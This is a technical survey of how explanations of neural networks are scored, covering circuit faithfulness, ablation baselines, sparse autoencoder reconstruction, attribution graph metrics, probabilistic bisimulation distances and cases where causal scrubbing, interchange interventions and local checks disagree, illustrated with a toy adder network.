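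Each circuit's score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output probabilities and the network's, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Test performance was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network on separate prompts, and was always measured with resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better score has worse test performance. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, followed by the average loss in test performance, in percentage points, from trusting the score in those pairs.

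| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

In the "later year" task, the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", and an answer counts as correct if its year is later than the first. With zero ablation, choosing the lower-scoring circuit would have been slightly better than choosing the higher-scoring one.

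The comparison favours resampling, because the test that decides which circuit is better also uses resampling. Some of the misranking under resampling may be noise, since the median loss across the four tasks was 1 percentage point, or one prompt out of 100. Noise can't explain the results for zero ablation, where the median loss was 14 points and about two thirds of the misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

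Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by four search algorithms. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm, with average losses of 2 points or less. Over all four algorithms, the rates were 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Other scores still misranked pairs under resampling, 16.4% of them with a logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

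Their explanation resembles spoofing. The retained components receive replaced signals from outside the circuit, and a circuit can score well by handling those signals rather than by reproducing the network's usual computation. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact network, leaving the circuits unchanged. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

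Geng and colleagues don't propose this as a better score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit should compute itself. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using its mechanism. Their results therefore show that choosing a circuit by its faithfulness can miss the one that behaves most like the network, which is easier to find than the right mechanism.

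### Fixing the loss, and testing on other inputs

A recent study of weight-sparse transformers by Gao and colleagues avoids the ratio. For each of 20 simple programming tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15 under mean ablation. Each task has two possible answers, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right one a typical probability of about 86%. Because they compared circuit sizes at a fixed loss, they didn't have to choose a baseline. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. They also ran the reverse test and found that ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

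One circuit was tested without ablation. It is thought to track how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The intact model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Arora and colleagues used the same ratio to score circuits made of neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Many researchers build circuits from learned features instead because they expect individual neurons to be too entangled. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. The test used mean ablation and 40 held-out pairs of sentences per task, all built from templates, so the result may not carry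 over to more varied text.

Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for the same copying task from prompts with rare words and from prompts with common ones, then tested each circuit on the other prompts. The circuits looked different, but each also worked on the prompts it wasn't extracted from. In all models except the smallest, the edges shared by most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Such a test takes little compute, and here it prevented the false conclusion that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

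### Replacing activations by their reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder's features are meant to capture what is in an activation, not which components matter for a task. To test them, researchers replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and calculate the loss recovered as in causal scrubbing. The baseline is usually the loss with the activation set to zero, rather than the loss with shuffled labels. This baseline inflates the score, especially in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The loss can then be about as high as for random guessing, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. With a baseline that high, almost any reconstruction that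 leaves the model working scores above 90%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. It converted the loss of the network with the reconstruction in it into the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. The table applies this measure to a made-up model with a loss of 3, assuming that multiplying training compute by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. It compares a zero-ablation loss of 10 with a gentler baseline of 4.

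| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered, baseline 10 | Loss recovered, baseline 4 | Compute of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 3.20 | 97% | 80% | 28% |
| 3.37 | 95% | 63% | 10% |

The three reconstructions look almost equally good in the second column, but the worst of them undoes nine tenths of the training. A strong language model's loss is only slightly lower than a weak one's, and scoring against a zero-ablation baseline makes such small differences nearly invisible.

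The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy agrees that zero ablation isn't a great baseline, and says that he and his colleagues used it mainly for continuity with earlier work. But he doesn't consider training compute ideal either. It takes a lot of work to calculate, because it requires knowing how good smaller models are. It is also hard to compare across different parts of the network, since replacing an attention layer's output barely affects the loss, whereas replacing an MLP layer's output affects it more. He therefore published the raw losses so that readers can scale them as they like. That seems the best minimum standard, because any of these scores can be calculated from them.

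Even a low loss doesn't show that the features are useful. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* compared several autoencoder designs whose developers had mainly tried to improve reconstruction. The designs often scored similarly on its broader set of tests, which includes how easy the features are to interpret.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Another common measure is the fraction of variance explained. It compares the reconstruction's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

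In the adder, suppose an autoencoder reconstructs S and c perfectly but always returns 0 for T. The variances of S and c add up to 24.75, and the mean squared error is only 0.001, so the reconstruction explains 99.996% of the variance. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction also lowers the loss, because the network no longer makes its one mistake. But the reconstruction error contains all of the flag T, since it is 1 on the input 7, 7, 7 and 0 on the other 999 inputs.

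Whether real reconstruction errors contain mechanisms like this matters more than their average size, and a single score can't show whether they do. Arora and colleagues cite uninterpretable error terms as a drawback of learned features and a reason to prefer neurons, which need no reconstruction. In their comparison, they followed the usual practice of letting a circuit include an autoencoder's error as a component. Such a circuit can have high faithfulness even though part of its computation happens in a component that nobody can interpret.

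A reconstruction can also be accurate when the explanation is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine an Anthropic method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in English and another copy rebuilds the activation from the description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explain about 60% to 80% of the variance. They object that the description only has to identify the activation, so the reconstruction would be just as good if the two copies consistently used a false description for a certain kind of activation. They consider the evidence stronger when changing an internal state changes the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts.

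### Scores for attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a whole class of components. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model whose features imitate the MLP layers, and substitutes it for those layers to form a replacement model. For a given prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature influences the others and the output. The graph also has error nodes, which represent the transcoder's reconstruction errors.

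A simple check is how often the replacement model predicts the same next word as the original. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's paper, reports that the replacement model with the largest transcoder did so on 50% of prompts. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used per-task prompts to study how language models handle stored memories, and the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original 98.7% of the time. The two results come from different models and prompts, so they aren't evidence that transcoders improved.

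Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The replacement score is the share of influence from the input words to the output that travels only through features, without touching an error node.
- The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that affect the output more.

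This completeness score is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, and here higher is better. According to the blog post *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, Anthropic's replacement score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders that each imitate a single layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, averaged over 100 prompts.

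A graph can get a perfect replacement score simply by being large enough. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) drew graphs from neurons instead of transcoder features, and a graph with all the neurons scores 1.0. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not. Reports of a replacement score should therefore include the number of active units.

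One advantage of attribution graphs over the other scores in this section is that each graph describes a single prompt. Suppose the adder applies its flag by multiplying S + c by 1 − T, and the error node holds T. On an ordinary input, no influence passes through the error node, and the replacement score is 1. On 7, 7, 7, all the influence passes through that node, and the score is 0. An average over 100 random inputs would usually not show this difference.

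The gap between the two scores also shows how errors build up along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step avoids error nodes, only about 59% avoids them over five steps. A completeness score of 0.9 can therefore accompany a replacement score of about 0.6.

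## Local errors and probabilistic bisimulation metrics

Errors can build up along a path in an attribution graph, as they can in any explanation that describes a computation in several steps. Interchange intervention accuracy, causal scrubbing and faithfulness measure only the errors that remain at the network's final output. One can also measure the error of each step separately, or carry errors forward but give less weight to later steps.

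### Checking one step at a time

A locally consistent abstraction applies Jenner's commuting square to each variable of the explanation in turn. Take a variable X and the variables that feed into it. The experimenter records the activations a that the network uses to compute its counterpart of X, then follows both routes around the square for this one step, using the translation map τ. The local error at X is the distance between the two results, and the score of the whole explanation is the sum over its variables:

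total local error = Σ E[ d( τ(f(a)), f′(τ(a)) ) ], summing over the variables X

Here f is the network's rule for this step, f′ is the explanation's rule, and E is the average over the recorded activations.

Unlike interchange interventions, this test needs an explicit translation map for every variable. These maps are rarely known in advance, so they usually have to be learned by minimizing the local errors. The map at the output must leave values unchanged, because otherwise the maps could send every state to the same value and any explanation would fit.

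In the adder, the first step has no local error. In the second step, the explanation is off by 21 on the input 7, 7, 7, so the average error is 0.021. This equals the average error of the final output, because only the second step has any error. If the experimenter instead takes each activation from a different input, as in causal scrubbing, T is 1 on one run in a thousand regardless of S and c. The average error is then 0.0135, because S + c averages 13.5.

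### The double pendulum

A local check starts every step from the network's own activations, so an explanation's error in one step never carries over to the next. This can make a large difference when errors grow, as they do in simulations of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in position grow exponentially. Suppose a network simulates the pendulum with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and the explanation does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven. The explanation has the right algorithm and is almost exact at every step. After enough steps, however, it puts the pendulum in an entirely different position from the network's, so it would fail an interchange intervention test.

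A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each step adds a new error b and multiplies the existing error by a:

next error = a × current error + b

With b = 0.0000001 and a = 1.01, the local errors over 1,000 steps add up to 0.0001, while the global error reaches about 0.2. After 1,500 steps, the local errors add up to 0.00015, and the formula gives a global error of about 30. If the error is in an angle measured in radians, the two simulations are by then unrelated.

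The opposite happens if later steps shrink errors. With b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the local errors over 100 steps add up to 10, but the global error never exceeds 0.2. The sum of local errors is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error of the output. It is the better measure for someone who wants to know whether the explanation has the right algorithm, and it also shows which step is at fault. Someone who wants to predict the pendulum's position in five minutes needs the global error. (Local checks also accept as exactly correct some explanations that global checks reject.)

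### When two states of a random process are equivalent

Computer scientists who verify random processes have long used definitions that refer to only one step of a process but still imply something about its whole future. Their basic model is the labelled Markov chain. Each of its states has a label representing what an observer can see, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

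As Deng and Du (2018) recount in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation for such processes. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts states into classes so that any two states in the same class

- have the same label, and
- have the same probability of moving into each class.

Two states are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts them in the same class. Their successors can differ. If one state always moves to x, and another moves to y with probability 3/4 and to z with probability 1/4, the two can be bisimilar if x, y and z are bisimilar to one another. The definition covers only a single step, but it applies again at the next state, so bisimilar states have the same probabilities for everything an observer could see.

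This is the commuting square for random processes. The classes are the states of the explanation, and the translation map sends each state of the process to its class. In the adder, the states reached from (7, 7, 7) and (6, 8, 7) differ only in the flag T. They can't share a class, because one leads to the output 0 and the other to 21.

The definition requires probabilities to agree exactly, which is too strict for most practical purposes. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates, and a tiny change in them can make bisimilar states appear different. They and others therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance.

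### From a relation to a distance

Desharnais and colleagues introduced the distance in 1999, and van Breugel and Worrell showed in 2001 that it is the solution of an equation. For a process with labels, one can write this equation as

d(s, t) = max( label difference, λ × K(P_s, P_t) )

The label difference is 1 if s and t have different labels and 0 otherwise. P_s and P_t are the probability distributions over the states that follow s and t. The discount factor λ is at most 1, and smaller values give less weight to differences that appear later. K is the optimal-transport distance between the two distributions.

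Optimal transport treats a probability distribution as a pile of sand. K is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving sand takes work equal to its amount times the distance it travels. For example, suppose s always moves to x, while t moves to x with probability 1/4 and otherwise to a state at distance 1 from x. Three quarters of the sand must travel a distance of 1, so K is 3/4. *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini, 2016) gives a similar example, in which the distance between the two processes is 3/4 of λ.

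The equation is circular, because K depends on the distances between the next states, which are values of d. One can solve it by setting all distances to 0, computing the right-hand side for every pair of states, and repeating with the new distances until they stop changing. This gives the smallest solution, which the definition requires. The resulting distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

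### One process and four numbers

Suppose state s repeats forever. State t has the same label and also repeats, but at each step it has a probability of 0.001 of moving permanently to an end state with a different label. For example, suppose the adder runs on a new random input at each step, and the end state means that it has made at least one mistake. Then t is the adder with its flag, and s is the explanation without the flag.

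The end state is at distance 1 from s. If x is the distance between s and t, then

x = λ × (0.999x + 0.001)

because s repeats, while t either repeats too or moves to the end state. The solution is x = 0.001λ / (1 − 0.999λ). With λ = 0.99 this is about 0.09, and with λ = 1 it is 1. A measure that looks at only one step gives 0.001. The probability that t has left within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

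All four numbers are correct. They answer different questions:

| Number | Question |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | How likely is the explanation to go wrong in the next step? |
| 0.09 | How likely is it to go wrong during a run that has a 1% chance of stopping before each step? |
| 0.63 | How likely is it to go wrong within 1,000 steps? |
| 1 | How likely is it ever to go wrong? |

The second row shows what the discount factor λ means. With λ = 0.99, a run has a 1% chance of stopping before each step and lasts about 100 steps on average. λ therefore sets how long the explanation has to hold, and a distance is hard to interpret if λ isn't reported with it. For a network that someone will use a million times, λ = 0.99 discounts later errors far too heavily.

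### What the distance bounds

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) also describes the undiscounted distance without an equation, as the largest difference between two states in the value of any formula of a certain logic. These formulas include the probability of ever reaching a given label and the probability of always avoiding it. A small distance therefore guarantees that the two states differ little on every property the logic can express, including properties nobody has yet thought to check.

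However, the undiscounted distance is often large even when the probabilities differ very little. In the example above, it is 1 for any positive chance of leaving and 0 only when that chance is 0. Fatmi and colleagues give the example of two people tossing coins, one with a 50% chance of tails and the other with a 51% chance. If each person stops at the first tails, the distance is about 0.02. If they toss forever, the distance is 1, because an observer with unlimited time would be certain to tell the coins apart.

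It also depends on the relative size of errors in rare events. Suppose the explanation does include the end state but puts the chance of moving there at 0.002 per step instead of 0.001. By the same kind of calculation, the undiscounted distance is 0.5, although both processes are certain to reach the end state eventually.

Fatmi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity. Two states are robustly bisimilar if the random moves of two processes starting from them can be coordinated, without changing the probabilities of either process, so that the two are certain to meet eventually in the same state. A small error in the probabilities then changes the distance between the states only slightly. Two separate states that each repeat forever are bisimilar if they have the same label, but they are not robustly bisimilar because they never meet. An explanation that merges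 them is exact for the estimated probabilities but may still be wrong about the long run.

For decisions, the discounted distance has a more direct use. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state and receives a reward. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards under the best choices, with a reward n steps ahead multiplied by γ^n. Ferns and colleagues replace the labels with rewards between 0 and 1 and take the worst action:

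d(s, t) = max over actions of [ (1 − γ) × reward difference + γ × K(P_s, P_t) ]

The difference in value between two states is then at most d(s, t) / (1 − γ). The proof is by induction. Two states can differ in value only through their immediate rewards and the values of the states that follow. If the bound holds for the following states, moving probability from one of them to another changes the expected value by at most the transport cost divided by 1 − γ, so the bound also holds one step earlier. Ferns and colleagues later extended the metrics to processes with infinitely many states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

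In the example, suppose the end state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other states give no reward, and γ is 0.99. The end state then has a value of 100, s has a value of 0 and t has a value of about 9. The bound is 0.09 / 0.01, also about 9, so it is tight here.

### Allowing a small error at each step

Some researchers prefer to loosen the definition of bisimulation. In *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, Desharnais (2025) considers a channel that loses each message with probability ε. The undiscounted transport distance between this channel and a perfect one is 1, because the imperfect channel is certain to fail eventually. An engineer might still call it a good approximation. Its ε-distance, the smallest error per step that one has to allow, is only ε.

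*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several relations of this kind. All require related states to have the same label, but they differ in what else they allow and what they preserve.

| Relation | What it allows | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | For any set of next states, the other state may be up to ε less likely to reach a matching state | Probabilities of events within k steps, to within 1 − (1 − ε)^k |
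| ε-APB (approximate probabilistic bisimulation) | An error of ε, checked only for sets that contain every state related to one of their members | Properties that hold with some margin to spare |
| Up-to-(n, ε)-bisimulation | An error of ε at each of the next n steps, and anything after that | Properties with a fixed time limit, approximately |
| ε-perturbed bisimulation | Changes of up to ε in total to each state's probabilities, after which the match must be exact | At least what an ε-bisimulation preserves |
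| Weak and branching ε-bisimulation | An error of ε, ignoring stretches in which nothing relevant changes | The probability of ever reaching a goal, within a limit |

The first row gives the 63% in the worked example, where ε is 0.001 and k is 1,000. This example reaches the bound exactly, so the bound can't be improved in general. Spork and colleagues give a different bound for events without a time limit. The probability of ever reaching a goal differs by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the process either reaches the goal or can no longer do so. If that takes 50 steps on average and ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 0.05. This second bound requires a separate label for states that cannot reach the goal. In the worked example, s would need this label, so it would no longer count as similar to t.

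An ε-APB can be a poor guide, because it may relate two states that behave completely differently. Jenner's square matches steps one to one, and weak and branching bisimulations may help with this limitation. An ε-perturbed bisimulation resembles an idea discussed with the distances of Beckers and colleagues, that an approximate explanation can be read as an exact account of a slightly different network. The definition of an ε-perturbed bisimulation also limits how different that network may be.

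Merging similar states is also difficult because small differences can add up. Spork and colleagues describe a row of states in which the chance of moving to x rises by 1/n from each state to the next. Neighbours are similar, but the first state never moves to x and the last always does. An explanation has to put each state in exactly one group, so merging every similar pair would put the whole row in one group. Requiring all states in a group to be similar to one another solves this, but there may then be no single best grouping. For both the ε-perturbed relation and the version of ε-bisimulation with this requirement, deciding whether two states are related is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

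### Computing the distance

The repeated calculation that defines the discounted distance is reliable but slow. Each round multiplies the largest possible remaining error by λ. With λ = 0.99, it takes about 690 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.001, and each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. The method of Ferns and colleagues takes time roughly proportional to the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling that number makes it take about 16 times as long.

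Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, found a faster way to compute the bisimulation metric. They showed that it is an optimal-transport distance between two whole processes, rather than only between their next states. The distance is the smallest total discounted difference that can be achieved by running the two processes side by side and coordinating their random moves, provided neither process's next move depends on the other's future.

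This equivalence let Calo and colleagues use a standard shortcut from optimal transport. Their algorithm favors spread-out plans, which are much easier to compute, and improves the plans and the distances together instead of finding the optimal plan for every pair of states in every round. They report that it is significantly more efficient than the best earlier methods. A follow-up, *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), uses derivatives of the distance to fit the parameters of a Markov chain. In principle, one could use this method to fit an explanation to a process instead of only scoring it.

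The faster algorithm still works through all pairs of states. This is feasible for a process with a few thousand states, but not for a neural network layer, whose state is a list of thousands of real numbers.

### Merging neurons and compressing networks

Two lines of work apply bisimulation to neural networks, mainly to make the networks small enough to verify. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) groups neurons rather than states. Two neurons in a layer may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to a neuron's input) and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. In one example, a neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from two merged neurons, and another neuron in its layer receives 2 and 2 from the same pair. Both totals are 4, and the merged neurons always have the same activation as each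 other, so the two neurons they feed also have matching activations.

Replacing each group with a single neuron gives a smaller network with exactly the same outputs. Prabhakar proves this by showing that each layer commutes with the merging, as in Jenner's square, and gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such network. But few networks contain many neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also allows biases and total weights to differ by up to δ within a group.

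The error then grows from layer to layer, by the same rule as in the model of the pendulum. If the error going into a layer is at most ε, the error coming out is at most aε + b. Here a is the number of neurons in the layer before, times the largest weight, times the steepest slope of the activation function, and b is proportional to δ. Each layer can also double the error, because two neurons that are both within ε of their replacement may be 2ε apart. Over k layers, the bound is

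b × ( (2a)^k − 1 ) / (2a − 1)

Suppose a network has 50 neurons per layer, no weight above 0.1 and a slope of at most 1. Then a is 5, and over six layers the bound is 111,111 times b. The real error may be far smaller, since the bound assumes that all errors push in the same direction at full strength. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it isn't clear how loose the bound is in practice. But the pendulum shows that adding up small local errors would not be a substitute for the bound.

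Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use the term differently. Their approximate bisimulation error is the largest distance between the outputs of two networks on the same input. To compute it, they join the two networks into one that outputs the difference, then compute a region that contains every output the joined network can produce. Despite its name, the measure does not compare the networks' inner steps. For the adder and its explanation, the error is 21.

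They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 small networks. For 27 of these, they trained a compressed version with two hidden layers of 10 neurons instead of six layers of 50, then checked a safety property on the compressed version with an extra margin equal to the error. If the compressed version passes, the original must also satisfy the property, but if it fails, the original may or may not satisfy it.

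Checking the compressed versions proved 18 of the 27 original networks safe. Of the other nine, six were safe and three were not. Among the 24 safe networks, the check succeeded whenever the error was at most 0.0254 and failed whenever it was 0.0369 or more. This leak has a clear meaning because the safety property determines how much of it is acceptable.

Checking the first network took 463 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for its compressed version. The overall saving was proportionally smaller because the nine unsettled cases, which still needed a check of the original, included most of the slow ones. By the times that Xiang and Shao list, checking all 27 originals takes about 2,240 seconds, and the combined procedure takes about 1,800. The listed times also don't seem to include computing the error, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the whole original.

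### Bounded observers

Two states are bisimilar if no observer, however patient, could tell them apart. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, considers only observers with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Each observer is a small controller that chooses actions and sees observations, but not the underlying state. The distance between two histories is the largest optimal-transport distance between the observations that would follow, taken over all controllers in a chosen family. Adding controllers to the family can never reduce this distance, just as adding interventions to a list can never reduce the worst case over that list.

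If no controller in the family can distinguish two histories at all, one may merge them. Nixon proves that doing so wherever possible gives a unique smallest model that preserves everything the family can observe. Merging histories that are within ε of each other changes a controller's expected total reward by at most

L × T × ε

where T is the number of steps and L limits how much the reward can change with the observations. With L = 1, T = 10 and ε = 0.01, the change is at most 0.1. The bound is useful only if the rewards depend on what the controller can observe. In one of Nixon's test problems, the controller has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The penalty for opening the wrong door is 100, L is 110, and Nixon calls the bound vacuous.

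This approach might suit interpretability, because the user of an explanation of a network can also run only a limited number of tests of a certain kind. But Nixon's results concern small decision problems with finitely many states, such as moving around a grid, not neural networks.

### Language models

Machine learning has so far used bisimulation metrics mainly as a training target rather than a test. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual method for agents that act on images or other complicated inputs. Researchers train a network so that the distance between its internal representations of two situations matches their bisimulation distance. Situations that look different but lead to the same rewards then get similar representations.

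Very little of this work involves language models. *BiPACE* (2026) trains language-model agents and uses the model's hidden activations as a stand-in for a bisimulation-like distance to decide which steps of different runs are comparable. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the recursive idea to how consistently such agents behave. Both papers compare situations that an agent encounters rather than comparing a language model with an explanation of its internals.

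One reason may be that a single run of a network is deterministic. Each state has exactly one successor, so optimal transport is trivial and the distance reduces to the largest label difference along the run, with later differences discounted. If only the output has a label, the distance is the output error multiplied by a constant.

A language model usually writes text by drawing each word at random from the probabilities it has computed. This makes it a random process whose state is the text so far, and an explanation that predicts these probabilities is a second such process. If, for every text so far, the explanation's probability for any set of next words is within 0.001 of the model's, the two processes are ε-bisimilar with ε = 0.001. For a text of 1,000 words, the bound of Spork and colleagues then allows the probability of a given kind of text to differ by up to 63 percentage points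 between the two. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would require an error per word of about 0.00001.

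## Where the measures disagree

The pendulum simulation passes a local check and fails a global one. An explanation can also pass one method's test perfectly and fail another's. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) looked for such cases among four methods: full causal abstraction, which compares every variable after every intervention; the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues; causal scrubbing; and the local check of one step at a time. An explanation that passes full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and the local check. Jenner and colleagues think that in every other pair of methods, each accepts some explanation that the other rejects, though they hadn't written down a counterexample for every pair.

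### Four explanations that divide the methods

Small changes to the adder show each kind of disagreement. The first version has no flag, but it has an extra neuron that holds the digit a and feeds into nothing. In the explanation being tested, this neuron holds the product a × b. Swapping its activation between inputs changes neither the network's output nor the explanation's, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Scrubbing the neuron also has no effect, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. But the explanation fails both the local check and full causal abstraction, because no translation map can turn a alone into a × b. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule out invented mechanisms like this one, but they don't know whether it would remove the disagreement completely.

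Duplicated mechanisms reverse the results. Suppose two neurons each hold a + b, the network adds their average to c, and the explanation includes only one of the two neurons. On ordinary runs both neurons have the same value, so the local check finds no error. But an interchange intervention on the included neuron moves the network's output only half as far as the explanation predicts. With the base 2, 6, 3 and the source 9, 4, 1, the explanation gives 13 + 3 = 16, and the network gives (13 + 8)/2 + 3 = 13.5. The test succeeds only if a + b is the same for both inputs, so IIA is 6.7%. Scrubbing puts a random sum in the other neuron, and the explanation recovers only about 1% of the loss.

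It isn't obvious that this explanation should fail. It predicts every ordinary output correctly, although anyone who used it to edit the network would get half the effect they expected. Jenner and colleagues say the measures have different aims. The interchange test and scrubbing require an explanation to include every mechanism that matters to the output, but allow it to include invented ones. The local check allows omissions but not invented mechanisms. Full causal abstraction allows neither. Jenner was unsure what "matters to the output" should mean for someone who only wants to explain behaviour on actual inputs, where the second copy makes no difference.

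The third case brings back the flag T but removes 7, 7, 7 from the test inputs. T is 0 on all 999 remaining inputs, and the explanation treats T as always 0. An interchange intervention on a single digit can reveal the mistake. Replacing the first digit of 3, 7, 7 with the 7 from 7, 2, 5 sets T to 1, so the network outputs 0 instead of 21. Only about 0.09% of input pairs produce this error when the experimenter swaps the first digit, and none do when the experimenter swaps S. The local check misses the mistake even if the experimenter draws the three digits from separate inputs and happens to produce 7, 7, 7. The check only compares T with the explanation's value for T, without passing the 1 on to the output step, and a translation map that sends both 0 and 1 to 0 hides the change in T.

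Two kinds of ablation can also give conflicting results when activations hardly vary across the test inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that answers two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model depends on these neurons, but they seem to carry no information about which capital is correct. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this distinction.

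The fourth explanation computes nothing, since each of its variables, including its output, is a copy of the whole input. Causal scrubbing then permits replacements only from the original input, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss for any network. The other methods reject it because its output is three digits and the network's is a single number. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect this mismatch because it uses only the explanation's account of which replacements should be harmless, not its output.

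### Treeification

Scrubbing can also accept an explanation whose errors cancel out when averaged, even though a run-by-run comparison would reject it. But it is stricter than the other methods in one respect, because it treats the network's graph as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copies of the nodes along it. Jenner and colleagues call this treeification.

In their example, the input A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. The paths are A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D. On the original graph, D never combines more than two inputs, because setting B and C from two different inputs removes its dependence on the base input. In the tree, one copy of B feeds D and another feeds C. D can therefore receive the value of B on one input and a value of C computed from B on a second input and A on a third. An explanation may fail on such a mixture even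 if it passes every interchange intervention on the original graph. Separate copies also allow more specific claims, such as that an attention head matters only to one later head.

Computing one scrubbed output can take time exponential in the size of the explanation, because the number of paths through it can grow that fast. If each of 20 nodes feeds all the later ones, there are 2^18, or 262,144, paths from the first node to the last. A single interchange intervention or local check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. An experimenter could follow a random part of the tree instead, but Jenner and colleagues don't know how much of the extra strictness this would keep.

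### Five nodes and a majority vote

Interchange tests also depend on how many nodes the experimenter changes at once. Jenner and colleagues describe a network with five identical neurons, each of which checks whether a number x lies between 5 and 10. The network outputs True if at least three of them are True. The explanation gives the neurons different jobs:

- Two check whether x is at least 5.
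- Two check whether x is at most 10.
- One checks both conditions.

The explanation outputs True if at least four of its five variables are True. It describes four neurons incorrectly but still gives the right answer on every input.

The explanation also passes every test that changes a single node. In the network, all five neurons agree on an ordinary run, so one swap can't overturn the majority. In the explanation, a number in the range makes all five variables True, and one swap leaves at least four True. A number outside the range makes exactly two True, and one swap leaves at most three. A single swap therefore changes neither output, so IIA is 100%.

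Changing two nodes reveals the error. If x is 7 and the experimenter takes the first two neurons' values from a run on 1, the network still has three True neurons and outputs True. The explanation also has three True variables, but it needs four, so it outputs False.

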